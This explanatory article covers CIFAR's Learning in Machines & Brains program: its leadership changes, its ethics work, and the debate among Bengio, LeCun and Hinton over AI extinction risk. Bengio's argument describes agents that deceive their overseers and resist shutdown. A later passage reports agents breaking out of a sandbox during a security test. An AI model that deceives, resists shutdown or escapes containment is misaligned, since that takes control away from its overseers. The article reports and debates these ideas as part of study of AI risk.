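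LeCun probably left first, between spring 2019 and April 2022. Lerner (2022), in *Konrad Kording Appointed Co-Director the CIFAR Learning in Machines & Brains Program*, reported that Kording would start on 1 April 2022 and named only Bengio as the other co-director. If the program still had two directors, Kording either replaced LeCun or filled a post LeCun had already left. CIFAR doesn't seem to have announced the departure. The earliest dated evidence of LeCun's present role as an adviser is a May 2025 copy of his CIFAR biography.

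Bengio stepped down as co-director in 2025. The CV on his website lists him in the role from 2014 to 2025. Two biographies on the same page still describe him as co-director, as did CIFAR's biography in December 2025, although its heading already listed him as advisory committee chair. The CV is also out of date in places, but its end date is better evidence than the biographies because people more often forget to record the end of a job than record an end that never happened.

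The month is unknown, and so is the date Lillicrap started. A handover at the March renewal would make sense, because CIFAR's reviewers assess the proposed leaders as well as the plan. It would also fit with Bengio's change of role at Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, which announced on 28 March 2025 that he was giving up its scientific directorship (Mila, 2025). Bengio explained that his work on AI safety took a lot of time and was hard to combine with administrative duties. He may have left the CIFAR post for the same reason, but he was speaking only about Mila.

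The new directors know both neuroscience and machine learning, whereas Bengio and LeCun had been known mainly for building learning machines. Kording is a professor of neuroscience and computer science who had been an associate fellow since 2017. Lillicrap took a doctorate in systems neuroscience before joining DeepMind in 2014, according to CIFAR's *Timothy Lillicrap*, and wrote a 2020 review, "Backpropagation and the brain", with Hinton and others.

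### The program's work on ethics

In May 2019, members of the program met outside experts in law, policy and design to discuss the ethics of AI. Bengio and LeCun attended, as did Jack Clark of OpenAI and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell of Google. CIFAR's summary covers the ethical design of AI, bias and fake content. Its recommendations include that junior researchers should be able to raise ethical problems at work without fear, and that people should avoid "wild speculations" about AI's effects, good or bad. Four years later, Bengio and LeCun disagreed about whether the idea that AI could cause human extinction was wild speculation.

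The program's output in 2021 was modest. In February, *A focus on ethics in AI research* (Kung, 2021) collected examples of what members were already doing. Joëlle Pineau and Hugo Larochelle had helped introduce a checklist at NeurIPS, formerly NIPS, to make results easier to reproduce. A year later the organisers, including Raia Hadsell, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Richard Zemel and his colleagues had designed a system that learns to pass a decision on when it has too little information to make it responsibly. These were the members' own projects, and it is unclear how much the program contributed to any of them.

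CIFAR's news for the program includes its March 2021 brief about an event called "A Culture of Ethical AI". The brief is easy to confuse with *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), CIFAR's report on a workshop for conference organisers. CIFAR held that workshop with two other organisations and filed the report under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a national scheme it runs.

Between March and July 2026, CIFAR removed a section on privacy, accountability and transparency from LMB's page. In it, called "Path to Societal Impact", CIFAR had invited people from industry, civil society, healthcare and government to talk with the program's fellows. CIFAR also cut the list of selected papers in that period, so it may only have been shortening the page. Members may have continued to work on ethics, although the program's news archive has no ethics events after 2021.

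### CIFAR's separate program on AI safety

Most of CIFAR's current work on the dangers of AI belongs to a different program. The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 and gave CIFAR $27 million to run an independent research program for it. The program spent $2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Its co-directors are Catherine Régis, a legal scholar at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto.

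The CAISI program covers bias, disinformation, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the program would focus at first on known and emerging risks instead of the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's survival. The program also takes part in an international coalition, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, that funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that four Canadian projects would each receive up to $165,000 a year.

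Bengio also leads one of the CAISI program's first ten projects, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CKPG Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). The $100,000 for the project came from the CAISI program, not from LMB.

### The split over AI risk

The disagreement between Bengio and LeCun became widely known in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but LeCun did not.

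In June, Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides in one of the Munk Debates, a public series in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio's side beforehand, and a slightly smaller majority did afterward. Under the rules, that shift made LeCun and Mitchell the winners.

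LeCun had left the co-directorship by then, so the public split is unlikely to have been the reason.

### Bengio's argument

Bengio and his colleagues set out his position in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Companies are building AI agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals, and are trying to make them more capable than people. Developers train these agents partly by rewarding results, but a reward is only a rough measure of what people want, and an agent can sometimes score better by cheating or deceiving its overseers. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve if nobody switches the agent off. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore resist human control even if nobody designed it to, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. Bengio argues that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies precautions when the possible loss is this large.

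Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 as his attempt at a technical answer. It aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without having goals of its own. Scientist AI could also act as a check on AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm. A separate rule would block the action if that probability were above a set limit.

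One difficulty is that the estimates would have to be accurate for rare and unfamiliar harms, where data is scarcest. Another is that companies would have to accept the cost of the checks while competing to sell more capable agents.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun has long held that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans have drives for survival and power because they evolved as social animals. Machines have no such history, so they would have those drives only if people built them in. Bengio argues that even without such drives, an agent might avoid being switched off because it couldn't finish its task otherwise. LeCun replies that engineers can give a machine other objectives that limit how it pursues the task. The two therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to specify those limits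 and make them hold in a system more capable than its designers.

LeCun also thinks today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to his Dartmouth biography. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he founded the company to build "world models" and considers language models a dead end. A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of an action, so a machine can compare possible actions before choosing one.

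LeCun's approach addresses the problem with video that he, Bengio and Hinton had called unsolved in 2021. It predicts an abstract representation of the next scene instead of every pixel, so the system can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. Both former co-directors want AI with a better model of the world, but LeCun wants the AI to use that model to plan and act, while Bengio wants to keep the AI free of goals.

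LeCun restated his case at an event in Seoul in October 2026. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that a dominating AI can't appear suddenly because progress comes gradually in many separate fields. He added that, with suitable standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, also reported his view that current AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Success in these two large exceptions doesn't show that a language model can handle the physical world, but an AI system wouldn't need a body to do serious damage through software.

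That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Better isolation might well have prevented the break-in. But agents escaping a sandbox while carrying out a task also fit Bengio's worry about systems that pursue goals in ways nobody intended, although this is far from evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

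LeCun also attacks the motives and judgment of people who warn about AI. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push" and called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded". LeCun has an interest too, since AMI Labs stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models. Neither accusation shows whether the technical arguments are right.

### Hinton's argument

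Hinton's main reason for concern comes from the question he founded the program to study. For decades he had hoped that understanding the brain would lead to better learning machines. In 2023 he said he had begun to think digital systems might already learn in a better way than brains do.

Part of Hinton's argument is that identical copies of a digital network can share what they learn. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can then combine the changes to their weights so that every copy gains what the others learned. People can share knowledge only slowly, through language and demonstration, because the connection strengths in one brain would be useless in another. Hinton also noted that large language models hold far more facts than any person does, with far fewer connections than a human brain. He suggested that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the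 brain's.

This gives Hinton a reason to expect AI to overtake people, but it doesn't show that machines will want to take control, and people still learn many things from much less data. He also doubts that less intelligent beings can easily control more intelligent ones. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, a personal judgment not based on a model or data. Forlini's October 2026 article still described Hinton and Bengio as deeply concerned about AI's risks, and LeCun as the only one of the three who was not.

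### Did the program take a side?

LMB doesn't seem to have taken a public position on extinction risk. Its news archive covers ethics discussions, awards and research, but contains no statement on the subject. Its members' jobs don't suggest a shared view either. LeCun advises the program with Bengio as chair, and one of its associate fellows, Simon Kornblith, works at Anthropic.
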